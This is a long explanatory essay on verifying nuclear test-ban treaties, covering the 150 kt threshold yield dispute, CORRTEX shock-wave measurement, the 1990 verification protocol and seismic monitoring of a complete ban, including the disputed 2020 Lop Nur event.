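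The administration held to its finding that Soviet violations were likely. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a House committee that the United States aimed to verify Soviet compliance "beyond reasonable doubt". He said it couldn't yet do so, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely. But doubt about whether a state has complied is not evidence that it hasn't. Because the measurements were uncertain by a factor of 2, a state testing legally near the limit could never have met Burns's standard. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

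### Checking the correction

The first direct check came in 1988, when each side let the other's scientists measure one explosion from close by at its test site. The two governments had agreed that both explosions would be between 100 and 150 kt. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* reports that, if the yields were in that range, the seismic readings agreed with the earlier estimates of the bias. The difference between 100 and 150 kt corresponds to about 0.14 magnitude units, so anyone without the exact yields could confirm that a large bias existed but could hardly tell a bias of 0.30 from one of 0.40.

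Better data existed, because during the talks the Soviet Union had given the United States the yields of five past tests and of its own test in the joint experiment. According to van der Vink and Paine, the US government refused to release the yields, even though the Soviet Union had given permission. A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act had not forced their release by the time the Soviet Union dissolved.

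In 1989 three Soviet scientists, Bocharov, Zelentsov and Mikhailov, published an article in the journal *Atomnaya Energiya* on 96 underground explosions at Semipalatinsk, with yields for many of them. Western seismologists had Lg readings from the array in Norway for four of the more recent explosions. Van der Vink and Paine plotted those readings against the published yields, and all four agreed to within a factor of 1.3, the accuracy the US government claimed for CORRTEX.

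This is encouraging, but four points is a small sample. The comparison also mainly tests whether the yields are right relative to each other. It would not reveal whether the Soviet scientists had understated all of them by the same fraction. The 1988 measurement could have revealed that, but the public never saw the number.

At 150 kt, the 1992 Balapan formula gives a magnitude of 6.08, while the Nevada formula gives 5.68. The gap of 0.40 is at the top of the range that seismologists defended in the 1980s and more than double the half-correction of 1977. Explosions in different kinds of rock would shift the gap a little, but on this evidence the early American estimates were far too high, and the Soviet Union was probably keeping to the limit or close to it. A few tests may have slightly exceeded 150 kt, and seismology from outside the country could not have ruled that out.

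### A limit in the instrument's own unit

Most of this quarrel was about converting seismic magnitude to kilotons. An earlier American proposal did not require that conversion because it set its limit in magnitude. Richards and Zavales recount that on 11 February 1960, at the test ban talks in Geneva, the United States proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere and under water, as well as underground tests above a threshold of seismic magnitude 4.75. It also asked for a yearly quota of on-site inspections, probably enough to visit 30 percent of unidentified seismic events, or about 20 a year in the Soviet Union.

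The Soviet Union at first insisted on a complete ban. On 19 March it accepted the magnitude threshold and offered to end all underground tests that produced "seismic oscillations of magnitude 4.75 conventional units or above". But it offered no quota of inspections, and it wanted a moratorium on the smaller tests the threshold would have allowed. The United States was still proposing 4.75 in March 1961. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 set no limit on the size of underground tests.

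Under a magnitude limit, the verifier measures the quantity that the treaty restricts. Nobody has to convert magnitude to yield, so a mistake about the rock in Kazakhstan can't lead to a false accusation. But the limit then restricts the two sides' yields unequally. In 1960, American experts estimated from very few explosions that a magnitude of 4.75 meant 19 or 20 kt. Later formulas give about 10 kt in Nevada and only 2.5 kt at Balapan in Kazakhstan. A magnitude limit that allowed exactly 150 kt in Nevada would have held Soviet tests at Balapan to about 44 kt.

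Nobody at Geneva knew this, since the Soviet Union had not yet tested underground. The one hint came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in a chamber in Kirgizia and the Soviet side reported seismic waves as strong as those from a 5 kt nuclear explosion in Nevada. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, refused to believe the report without more details. Richards and Zavales now find it plausible, and would expect a magnitude of about 4.5 from both explosions.

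Magnitude could also be disputed. At a technical meeting in 1959, the two sides couldn't agree on the magnitudes of two American tests, Blanca and Logan. The structure of the mantle makes the waves faint in a "shadow zone" between about 1,000 and 2,000 km from an explosion. The Americans wanted to include stations in that zone in the average, which lowered the magnitudes, and the Soviet scientists wanted to leave them out. A treaty written in magnitudes would have had to specify which stations counted and how to average their readings. Even then, readings would have scattered on both sides of 4.75.

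The limit would also have applied to ground shaking rather than the power of the weapons, which was both governments' actual concern. A state could have tested bigger bombs without breaking the rule by setting them off in large underground cavities, which muffle the shaking.

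## Measuring yield at the test site

Seismologists outside the Soviet Union had to infer the yield of a Soviet test from waves that had traveled through thousands of kilometers of rock. From 1983, the Reagan administration argued for measuring the explosion from about ten meters away. Its preferred method, hydrodynamic yield measurement, estimates the yield from the speed of the shock wave near the explosion, where the pressure is so high that rock flows like a liquid. A more powerful explosion drives the shock wave outward faster.

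Enrico Fermi used a simple version of this principle to estimate the yield of the first nuclear test within seconds, according to Lamb (1988), *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*. Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, did some of this work for the Office of Technology Assessment. The office's appendix on the subject relies on his work, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

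### A cable in the rock

The American technique is CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. For a test near 150 kt, the testing state drills a hole about 650 meters deep and lowers the device into it in a canister. The verifier needs a parallel "satellite hole" about ten meters away and slightly deeper. An electrical cable in the satellite hole leads up to a recorder, which the *Science* article *Test ban compliance* describes as the size of a suitcase.

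The recorder sends electrical pulses down the cable, and each one bounces back from the far end. When the device explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, short-circuiting it. Later pulses bounce back from the crushed point. As the shock wave grows, that point moves up the hole and the pulses return sooner. They travel at about 200,000 km a second, so each return time gives the length of cable still intact. The recorder can take a reading every 10 microseconds, and a typical timing error misplaces the crushed point by only about 5 cm.

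The analyst then has to calculate the distance from the device to the shock front. Suppose the satellite hole is 10 meters from the device, and the shock wave has crushed the cable up to 15 meters above the point it reached first. By Pythagoras' theorem, the front is √(10² + 15²), or 18.0 meters, from the device. If the hole is really 11 meters away, the front is at 18.6 meters. That one-meter error would make the yield estimate about a sixth too low, so surveyors mapped the holes with lasers or gyroscopes.

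### From radius to yield

Repeating this for every pulse produces a curve of radius against time. To convert it into a yield, analysts use the Los Alamos formula:

R = 6.29 W^(1/3) (t/W^(1/3))^0.475

Here R is the radius of the shock front in meters, W is the yield in kilotons, and t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds. For a 150 kt explosion, the formula gives a radius of 11 meters after about half a millisecond and 24 meters after 2.7 milliseconds.

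The yield appears twice in the formula, and the two appearances partly cancel. Collecting the powers of W gives an exponent of (1 − 0.475)/3, or 0.175:

R = 6.29 W^0.175 t^0.475

At any given moment, doubling the yield increases the shock front's radius by only 13 percent. Solved for yield, the formula makes yield proportional to the radius raised to the power 1/0.175, or about 5.7. Measuring the radius 5 percent too large therefore makes the estimated yield 32 percent too large, and measuring it 5 percent too small makes the estimate 25 percent too small. To estimate the yield within a factor of 1.3, the analyst has to know the radius to within about 5 percent.

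According to the Office of Technology Assessment, for yields near 150 kt, an error of one meter in the radius changes the estimate by about 50 kt. The formula gives that figure at a radius of 17 meters, near the middle of the range analysts use. The same error changes the estimate by 77 kt at the start of the range and 36 kt at the end. (Lamb agrees with the first figure but gives 18 kt for the second, which doesn't follow from the formula.) By the formula, the recorder's 5 cm error accounts for only 2 to 4 kt. Most of the uncertainty comes from the position of the cable, the surrounding rock and the construction of the test.

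CORRTEX records a length that engineers can measure to within centimeters but that depends only weakly on the yield. Seismic estimates are less sensitive to measurement error. With the published Nevada formula, a 5 percent error in the size of a seismic wave changes the estimated yield by only about 6 percent. But the same explosion can produce waves of very different sizes at different test sites.

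The rock matters for CORRTEX too. Analysts fitted the constants 6.29 and 0.475 to past explosions rather than deriving them from theory, and almost all of those explosions were in Nevada, mostly in silicate rocks. In those rocks, shock fronts from explosions of equal yield reach nearly the same radius at the same time during a short interval, which the formula describes. According to Lamb, nobody understood very well why the interval existed, and in some other kinds of rock it doesn't. Different groups had also used different constants, and one group's revisions had changed its estimated yields by tens of percent.

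The State Department gave a more reassuring explanation, placing the measurement in the "strong shock" region, where the wave is so violent that the type of rock hardly matters. But in that region the exponent of time should be 0.4 instead of 0.475, and Lamb calculates that by the time of the measurement the wave has slowed to a few times the speed of sound in the rock. A verifier in Kazakhstan would therefore have had to check that the rock there behaved like Nevada's. This is the seismologists' problem on a much smaller scale, involving tens of meters of rock instead of thousands of kilometers.

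### Which data to use

Piledriver, an American test in granite with an announced yield of 62 kt, shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. The published data come from SLIFER, CORRTEX's predecessor, which also used a crushable cable. (All CORRTEX data were still classified in 1988.) Each point on the curve of radius against time gives a separate yield estimate. The estimates start too high, fall to about the right value, and then rise again, forming a U when plotted.

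Van der Vink and Paine compare two ways of reading this record of a single explosion, both using the same formula. A window of 4.5 milliseconds gives estimates from about 45 to 175 kt, with an average of 110 kt, which is more than three-quarters too high. A narrower window gives estimates from 45 to 75 kt, with an average of 60 kt.

Analysts had a standard rule for choosing the window, which runs from 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds with both limits multiplied by the cube root of the yield in kilotons. For 62 kt, the window is 0.4 to 2.0 milliseconds. Since the yield is not yet known, the analyst guesses it, picks the window, calculates a new yield and repeats until the answer settles. A guess that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the window by only about a quarter, so the first guess can be rough. But the rule comes from experience with known explosions, and two governments that disagreed about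 a test could have disagreed about the window as well.

Sometimes no choice of window gives an accurate estimate. Lamb applied the formula to a small explosion in alluvium, the loose sediment that fills Nevada's valleys. The estimates ranged from 30 to 82 percent of the true yield, and those inside the standard window averaged about 60 percent. The estimates didn't form a U, and that would at least have warned an analyst that something was wrong.

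The canister that holds the device can distort the reading even more. It can be up to 15 meters long, while the measurement of a 150 kt explosion starts only 11 meters from the center. If the device sits at one end, energy rushes to the other end and the shock wave starts as a long cylinder instead of a sphere. Van der Vink and Paine report that this can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four, and that different materials inside the canister can cause errors of 20 to 30 percent. This was not a serious problem in the American weapons program because the people measuring the yield knew how the test was built, but a foreign verifier would know only what the host disclosed.

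### What the host had to allow

To get an accurate reading, the verifier needed a good deal of access and some control over the test. Drilling the holes and installing the device typically took eight to ten weeks. The Office of Technology Assessment expected foreign staff to be at the test site for about ten weeks before each test and during it, so they would have seen many of the preparations. They would also have needed rock samples, either from their own satellite hole or from the wall of the hole that held the device.

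The host would have had to accept limits on the test, such as a maximum length for the canister, a maximum width for the hole and particular materials for filling it. The verifier would have had to examine the outside of the canister to check these limits. This might reveal little about an ordinary warhead, but the United States was then also studying nuclear directed-energy weapons, which channel part of an explosion's energy in a chosen direction. Their tests used larger and more complicated canisters and instruments, whose arrangement could reveal parts of the weapon's design.

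Another concern was the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy from the explosion that CORRTEX uses to mark the moment of detonation. The detailed shape of the pulse also contains information about the weapon's design and performance, and a long cable next to the device makes a good antenna. American engineers designed the recorder not to capture this detail, and the United States could insist on the same for Soviet equipment in Nevada. Lamb also suggests enclosing the recorders in metal cages that block radio signals. Each side therefore had to limit what the other's instruments could record while still letting them measure the yield.

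After studying all this, the US government decided that it could accept Soviet inspectors in Nevada. The weapons laboratories found the limits on canisters manageable for the tests planned for the next several years, but gave no assurance about the period after that.

Some tests were also too small for CORRTEX to measure, because the cable has to be closer to the device for smaller explosions. For a 10 kt explosion, the satellite hole must be within about 4 meters of the device, and drilling two parallel holes that close together, hundreds of meters deep, was at or beyond the limit of the technology. In 1988, Lamb thought that nobody could confidently use the method to enforce a cap below several tens of kilotons.

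CORRTEX also can't detect a secret test of any size, because the cable has to be in the ground before the explosion, in a hole beside a device whose location the host has revealed. Under a cap, a state has some reason to give inspectors this access for the legal tests it wants to carry out, but it would not do so for a test it meant to keep secret.

### The argument over accuracy

The administration made its case in two State Department reports of August 1986, which Lamb quotes. According to one, remote seismic methods "do not provide yield estimates with the accuracy required for effective verification". In Nevada, CORRTEX had agreed to within 15 percent with radiochemical measurements, which determine yield from the explosion's debris. Radiochemistry was usually more accurate but could reveal too much about the weapon to be useful under a treaty. The State Department expected CORRTEX to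 be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at the Soviet test site for explosions above 50 kt, compared with a factor of 2 for seismology.

That improvement would have made violations easier to detect. If the errors are random, a single 200 kt test will be measured at 150 kt or less about one time in five with an uncertainty factor of 2, one time in 12 with a factor of 1.5, and one time in 60 with a factor of 1.3. The improvement matters most against a state that cheats only once, because inspectors can't reduce the error by averaging over several tests.

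The Office of Technology Assessment argued that seismology could also achieve a factor of 1.3. In its view, the factor of 2 described routine practice, which relied on P waves from an uncalibrated site. Most seismologists thought that adding surface waves and Lg waves would bring the factor closer to 1.5, and the office expected calibration to reduce it to 1.3 for explosions above 50 kt. CORRTEX could help by measuring a few calibration explosions, after which foreign staff would not need to stay at the test site.

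Both figures of 1.3 were forecasts. The CORRTEX figure was based on four experiments with satellite holes in Nevada, although analysts had used cables in the main hole about 100 times. The seismic figure also came from Nevada, where analysts had far better records than for any Soviet site. In their later study of Novaya Zemlya, Fisk and colleagues got no lower than about 1.45, using yields of doubtful quality. It was reasonable to expect the two methods to perform about equally well, but in 1988 nobody had shown that they would.

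Supporters of CORRTEX also told Congress that it was a "direct" measurement and therefore free of bias. Lamb rejects the distinction, because both methods record a signal that has passed through rock and need a model of how the rock changed it. The treaty's eventual definition was more careful than the testimony. Under that definition, the measurement of the shock wave is direct, but the yield is derived from the measurement.

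The other dispute was about how much accuracy the treaty needed. In 1974 the US government had accepted a factor of 2. It now required a factor of 1.3, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people believed it had chosen this number only because CORRTEX could achieve it. The office argued that a standard should be based on the harm a violation could do rather than on the appeal of a particular instrument. Lamb also asked how much accuracy was needed, and worried that if the public came to see 1.3 as the minimum for any testing treaty, a much lower cap might look impossible to verify, even though at 1 kt a factor of 2 covers a range of only 1.5 kt.

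The administration argued that even an occasional violation of 300 to 450 kt now mattered militarily. That was a reason to want something better than a factor of 2, but it doesn't explain why the factor had to be 1.3. With a factor of 1.5, the chance that a 300 kt test would be measured at 150 kt or less is only about 1 in 2,500. That figure is unreliable because it comes from the tail of the curve and leaves out bias, but the real chance could be many times greater and still be small. Either better seismology or CORRTEX would have met the administration's stated concern.

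When the Office of Technology Assessment presented its study to a House committee in 1988, administration witnesses called it "flawed" and said that nobody should use it to challenge the course of the negotiations. The committee asked for technical evidence but received none, according to van der Vink and Paine, and the chairman complained about this in a foreword to the published hearing. One of them directed the study, but the chairman's foreword is on the record.

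### Was it a delaying tactic?

Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that the dispute served to delay a complete ban on testing. CORRTEX is useless for verifying a ban, so while the two governments negotiated over it, they were not working on the instruments that a ban would need. Their best evidence comes from a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, who said soon after leaving office in 1988 that some people in the government regarded CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues", because time spent on it would help hold off demands for a ban. White House officials had privately told *Scientific American* much the same.

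The timing also fits. On 8 August 1986, the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for tests above 1 kt if the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted American monitoring. The House dropped the measure before that autumn's Reykjavik summit, when the administration agreed to submit the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its companion to the Senate. The debate then turned to verifying the treaty's 150 kt limit.

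The administration described its purpose differently in a statement of 19 December 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), responding to the Soviet Union's call for a moratorium on all nuclear explosions. It said that the president had long sought talks on the "improved verification procedures necessary for any testing limitations" and had invited Soviet experts to Nevada, without conditions, to measure an American test "with any instrumentation devices they deemed necessary". The invitation isn't quite what one would expect from a government that wanted to impose its own instrument, though it committed the administration only to a visit.

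The administration was also open about its opposition to a ban. Its published policy treated a complete ban as a long-term objective and held that some testing would remain necessary for as long as the United States relied on nuclear deterrence. So it probably would not have negotiated a ban in the 1980s even if seismology had been perfect. The argument over CORRTEX seems to have done more to help the administration defend that refusal in Congress than to cause it. A bad motive for supporting CORRTEX wouldn't make the instrument less accurate. Some officials may have liked it because it wasted time, while others liked it because it would have caught a single test of 200 kt.

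The two governments compared the methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which covered two explosions under an agreement of 105 single-spaced pages. The first was Kearsarge, an American test in Nevada on 17 August, with an expected yield of about 140 kt. CORRTEX reportedly gave readings of 155 to 163 kt, which would have put the United States over the limit, while Soviet seismology gave 140. According to Lamb, the American seismic network also reportedly gave about 140. If the true yield was 140 kt, the highest CORRTEX reading was about 16 percent too high, slightly more than the 15 percent error that the State Department claimed for Nevada but well within a factor of 1.3. That reading was also below the 180 to 190 kt that the Office of Technology Assessment thought was needed to infer a likely violation. The American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said that the yield was clearly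 below the limit. One explosion can't establish which method is better, and press reports described the yield used in this comparison only as expected.

### The protocol of 1990

In the end the two governments didn't choose between the methods. They wrote a new verification protocol that allowed both, and it entered into force with the treaty in December 1990. Its text appears in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974). What the verifying state may do depends on the yield that the testing state plans:

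| Planned yield | What the verifying state may do |
|---|---|
| Above 50 kt | Measure the yield hydrodynamically, seismically from designated stations, or both. If it gives up the hydrodynamic measurement, it may inspect the site instead. |
| Above 35 kt and up to 50 kt | Inspect the site |
| 35 kt or less | Monitor from outside, except under the yearly quota |

An on-site inspection lets the verifier gather its own data on the conditions of the test and check the host's declarations, but it doesn't measure the yield. The protocol provides for core samples at least 2 cm across and rock fragments of at least 10 cubic centimeters, and it allows inspectors to work around the clock if the site's safety rules permit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) describes the treaty as the first under which the two states agreed to share data about their testing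 programs.

Because these rights depend on the planned yield, a state could try to avoid them by declaring a small test and setting off a large one. But a state that declared 50 kt and exceeded the 150 kt limit would have understated the yield by at least a factor of three. Seismic estimates with a factor-of-2 uncertainty would usually reveal that, and calibrated estimates almost always would. The protocol therefore needed accurate measurement only for tests declared to be fairly large, and could rely on distant seismometers for the rest.

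The yearly quota was there in case a state kept its tests small and never let the other side practice. In each of the first five years, if a state held fewer than two tests above 50 kt, the other could still use the hydrodynamic method on two of that state's largest tests. From the sixth year, the quota fell to one. A state couldn't avoid measurement by postponing a test until the following year, because the right to measure that test carried over and was added to the new year's quota. Opening a new test site started another five years at two tests a year.

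Other rules protected the measurement. The protocol counted all explosions within a circle two kilometers across and within a tenth of a second as one test and added up their yields, so a state couldn't divide a 300 kt explosion into two legal tests side by side. If the verifier planned to use the hydrodynamic method, the canisters had to be at least 50 meters apart. Because a large cavity muffles seismic waves, the two sides had to agree in advance on how to verify any test above 35 kt in a cavity larger than 20,000 cubic meters (roughly a sphere 34 meters across). If the host moved a test by more than a minute of latitude or longitude, or raised its planned yield from 50 kt or less to above 50 kt, the verifier could change its plans and the host might have to wait another 180 days.

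The drafters also had to provide for tests whose canisters or holes were too unusual for CORRTEX to measure the yield reliably. Their solution was close to what the Office of Technology Assessment had recommended. If a state planned such a test above 50 kt, the other state could demand a reference test with a standard layout. That state would measure the reference test's yield with CORRTEX, record both tests on its own distant seismic instruments, and use the reference test to calibrate its seismic estimate of the unusual test's yield.

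The United States never used any of these rights on a Soviet test. They applied only to tests held at least 200 days after the treaty entered into force, which meant late June 1991 at the earliest, and the Soviet Union had set off its last nuclear explosion on 24 October 1990.

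## What a complete ban demands instead

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, finished in 1996, does not need the measuring rights in the 1990 protocol. A test of 20 tons breaks the treaty just as a test of 20 kilotons does, so the difficulty for a verifier is detecting small tests among a very large number of harmless events that look much the same on a recording.

### Earthquakes and mine blasts

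The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) puts the number of earthquakes worldwide each year at somewhat more than 7,000 of magnitude 4 or above and about 60,000 of magnitude 3 or above. In hard rock, an explosion of a few hundred tons produces magnitude 4, and one of about 30 tons produces magnitude 3. If the number of earthquakes keeps falling at the same rate at higher magnitudes, about 100 a year reach magnitude 6, roughly the size of a 150 kt explosion in Kazakhstan. A screening method that wrongly flagged one earthquake in a thousand would raise a false alarm about once in ten years at the size of the old cap, but more than once a week under a ban that the verifier tried to enforce down to 30 tons.

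Mines also produce explosions, perhaps a few hundred a year of magnitude 3 or above and many thousands of smaller ones. Miners usually break rock with a rapid series of small charges, which leaves a recognizable pattern in high-frequency recordings. But the Office of Technology Assessment warned that an event without that pattern may still be a chemical explosion. A single chemical charge fired deep underground produces seismic waves that look just like those of a small nuclear test.

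One of the best ways to tell an earthquake from an explosion also stops working for small events. A shallow earthquake produces surface waves six to eight times as large as those from an explosion with equally strong P waves. Much below magnitude 4, however, the surface waves are usually too weak to measure from far away. The analyst then has to rely on waves that travel through the crust and are strongest within about 1,200 km, and so needs a nearby station. These waves differ from region to region, so the analyst also needs recordings of earlier earthquakes and explosions in the same area.

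The Soviet test site in Kazakhstan shows how much a distant network can miss. Western seismologists documented most of its underground tests as they happened. After the Soviet Union broke up, seismologists gained access to archives of recordings from Central Asia and found 26 more nuclear explosions that the West had missed. Most were below 1 kt, but every one would have violated a complete ban.

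Small events can also take a lot of work to identify. On 31 December 1992, instruments detected an event of about magnitude 2.5 near Russia's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists needed several months to establish that it was a very small earthquake.

### From 10 kilotons down

A large underground cavity muffles a test by spreading the pressure over more rock. The greatest reduction on record is a factor of about 70. The effect is weaker at high frequencies, probably a factor of 7 to 10, which is one reason nearby stations are useful.

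The Office of Technology Assessment took such evasion into account in 1988 when it asked how low a limit on Soviet testing could go:

| Size of test | What the verifier could do |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kt | Monitor with high confidence, even from outside the country |
| From 10 kt down to 1–2 kt | Monitor with negotiated help: stations throughout the country, rules for chemical explosions, and restrictions that make muffling harder |
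| Below 1–2 kt | Perhaps detect a muffled test, but not identify it with confidence |
| Any size (complete ban) | Monitor down to some very low yield, beneath which nothing is certain |

With the negotiated help, most experts thought that a good network could monitor a limit of around 5 kt, though individual estimates ran from 1 to 10 kt. They disagreed partly about seismology and partly about what the Soviet Union would agree to. Without muffling, even a network entirely outside the Soviet Union could have identified explosions of about 1 kt.

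Later studies lowered the boundary. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that a state could not reliably hide a muffled test larger than 1 or 2 kt. Muffling does not reduce the amount of radioactive material, which may leak out, and the state also has to dig the cavity in secret and predict the yield correctly. The Soviet Union muffled a test of 8 to 10 kt in 1976, but the cavity was too small for that yield and the signal fell only about 15-fold. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

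The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) put the boundary lower still for Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America. With well-calibrated regional stations, a state there would have to keep even a fully muffled test below 1 kt to hold its risk of detection to 10 percent. The yield at which a verifier could be fairly sure of catching a test is higher, because that requires something like a 90 percent chance of detection. A state testing between those two yields would face a detection risk somewhere between 10 and 90 percent.

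The treaty's monitoring body, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), had 307 of its planned 337 facilities running in early 2026. On 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) said its network could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more. The 2002 study had projected that the finished network would detect unmuffled explosions as small as 30 to 60 tons across most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa.

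These figures may refer to different things, since detecting an event at three stations is easier than recognizing it as a possible nuclear test. Independent evidence gives the more modest figure some support, at least in western China. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* (Kitov, 2026) examined more than 5,000 events that CTBTO analysts had catalogued there since 2003. The catalogue appears to be complete only down to about magnitude 4, which corresponds to 250 to 400 tons by the two formulas in the 2002 study.

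Analysts can detect smaller explosions where they have recordings of earlier events nearby. Kitov compares new recordings with the waveforms of those events, which can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. At known test sites, this may reveal explosions of a few tons. The verifier's sensitivity therefore varies greatly from place to place, and a state might prefer to test where nobody has recorded an explosion before.

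### Too small to matter?

Critics of the treaty conclude that a complete ban can't be verified. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the German research institute SWP, lists doubts about verifying a ban in Russia and China among the reasons the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Taken literally, the critics' conclusion is right. In May 1998 India announced two tests of less than a kiloton, but no regional station recorded either of them, and seismologists couldn't tell whether they had taken place. The same stations had recorded a larger Indian test two days earlier so clearly that any signal from the small ones must have been at least 500 times weaker.

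The usual reply is that a test small enough to escape detection is also too small to matter much. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a ban could still count as adequately verifiable if its advantages outweighed the importance of any tests that went undetected. The National Research Council supported this reply in 2012, when it judged that Russia and China would need several tests of more than a kiloton each before they could deploy strategic weapons outside their past experience. A completed international network and well-funded American monitoring would probably detect those tests even if either country tried to hide them.

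That evidence does not show that hidden tests would be too small to matter. The same study found that an experienced nuclear power could use small hidden tests to check its computer models and modernize its arsenal, while a less experienced state might gain confidence in a crude weapon. The committee argued that the United States could respond to such advances without testing again. That is a judgment about military consequences, so someone who considers those small advances more important can accept all of the seismology and still call the ban unverifiable.

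A state that needs a series of tests also risks detection each time. If each test has an independent 10 percent chance of being detected, at least one of seven tests is more likely than not to be detected. But a state that has found a quiet site and a method that works will probably use both again, and whatever hid the first test may hide the others.

### What counts as zero

The treaty names no minimum yield and doesn't define a nuclear explosion. The usual interpretation, known as the zero-yield standard, depends on whether a chain reaction inside the device sustains itself and grows. In a chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split others. The treaty allows subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out, and forbids supercritical ones, in which it grows, however little energy they release.

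A "zero yield" test can therefore still release some nuclear energy. According to SWP, an American subcritical test releases fission energy equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT. The United States has carried out 34 of these tests since 1992.

Hydronuclear tests fall just over the line, and the National Research Council counts them among the tests that the treaty bans. In these tests, the chain reaction sustains itself but releases less energy than the conventional explosive that sets it off. Seismometers are little help in telling them from legal tests, because most of the shaking comes from the conventional explosive in both cases. An inspector would need measurements from close to the device, which the state might refuse for fear of revealing its design.

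Critics of the treaty have argued that, without a written definition, Russia could regard hydronuclear tests as legal. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, answers that all five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. Even if they agree on the definition, compliance would still have to be checked. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four countries to the Nevada test site, but China and Russia declined.

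### An event of magnitude 2.75

Very small tests became the subject of a public dispute in 2025. On 30 October, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis", citing Russian and Chinese testing. His energy secretary soon played the announcement down. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it to avoid detection. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests.

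The public evidence comes largely from one station in Kazakhstan. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, described a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles from the station. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

Seismologists outside the US government were less sure. The CTBTO at first reported no event consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) added that its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-ton level, and that those data alone were not enough to determine their cause confidently. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But an earthquake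 can look the same at a single good station, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.

SWP takes the accusation more seriously than most. It suggests the first signal was a muffled explosion and the second was the cavity collapsing. The CTBTO's coordinates weaken this explanation because they put the two events about 59 km apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese institute, adds that both points are more than 100 km from the test site. Locations for such weak events can be far off, so these distances don't rule the explanation out, but the public data give it little support.

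SWP's argument from size is partly circular. The State Department estimated the yield at 10 tons, assuming no muffling. SWP multiplies this by 20 to 40 to allow for a cavity and gets 200 to 400 tons, which it considers too large for a permitted experiment. Without a cavity, the estimate stays at 10 tons, which a conventional blast could explain. PISM (2026), a Polish institute, also considers a conventional explosion or a misread subcritical experiment possible. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the United States itself set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada in September 2026 to learn how to better detect muffled tests.

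By the formulas of the 2002 study, a magnitude of 2.75 means a yield of 5 to 22 tons without muffling, or 100 to 880 tons with muffling by a factor of 20 to 40. The highest figure is about 176 times the lowest, a far wider range than any in the dispute over the 150 kt limit. But the accusation depends only on whether the event was nuclear, not on its size.

When Kitov reprocessed the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020, an automatic search of the wider region also found 30 small events, 12 of them on the 22nd. Most fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining, but analysts would still have to review each one by hand.

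The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it enters into force, which requires nine more states to ratify it. In Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), CTBTO head Robert Floyd described an exercise under way in Namibia that November, in which about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practiced such an inspection. An inspection area is limited to 1,000 square kilometers and 50 km in any direction, so one inspection could not have included both of the CTBTO's locations for 2020. The National Research Council thought inspectors would probably find evidence of a test above about 100 tons if they knew where to look and the host didn't obstruct them. They might have found a muffled test of 200 to 400 tons, but could easily have missed one of 10 tons.

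Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that American officials had been quietly meeting with China amid doubts about its compliance. In October 2026, the Arms Control Association said that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations against China or Russia. On the public evidence, a secret Chinese test in 2020 is possible but far from proven.

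### Zero missiles

A ban can also be easier to verify than a cap, as the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles shows. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union had discussed letting each side keep 100 warheads on such missiles, outside Europe. Under that cap, a verifier would have had to keep count of missiles that moved on trucks. Seeing one on the road would not have shown a violation unless the verifier knew how many others there were.

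The treaty instead eliminated all of the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. After the deadline for destroying them, any such missile that an inspector or satellite found was a violation. The United States had favored eliminating these missiles worldwide partly because that would simplify verification.

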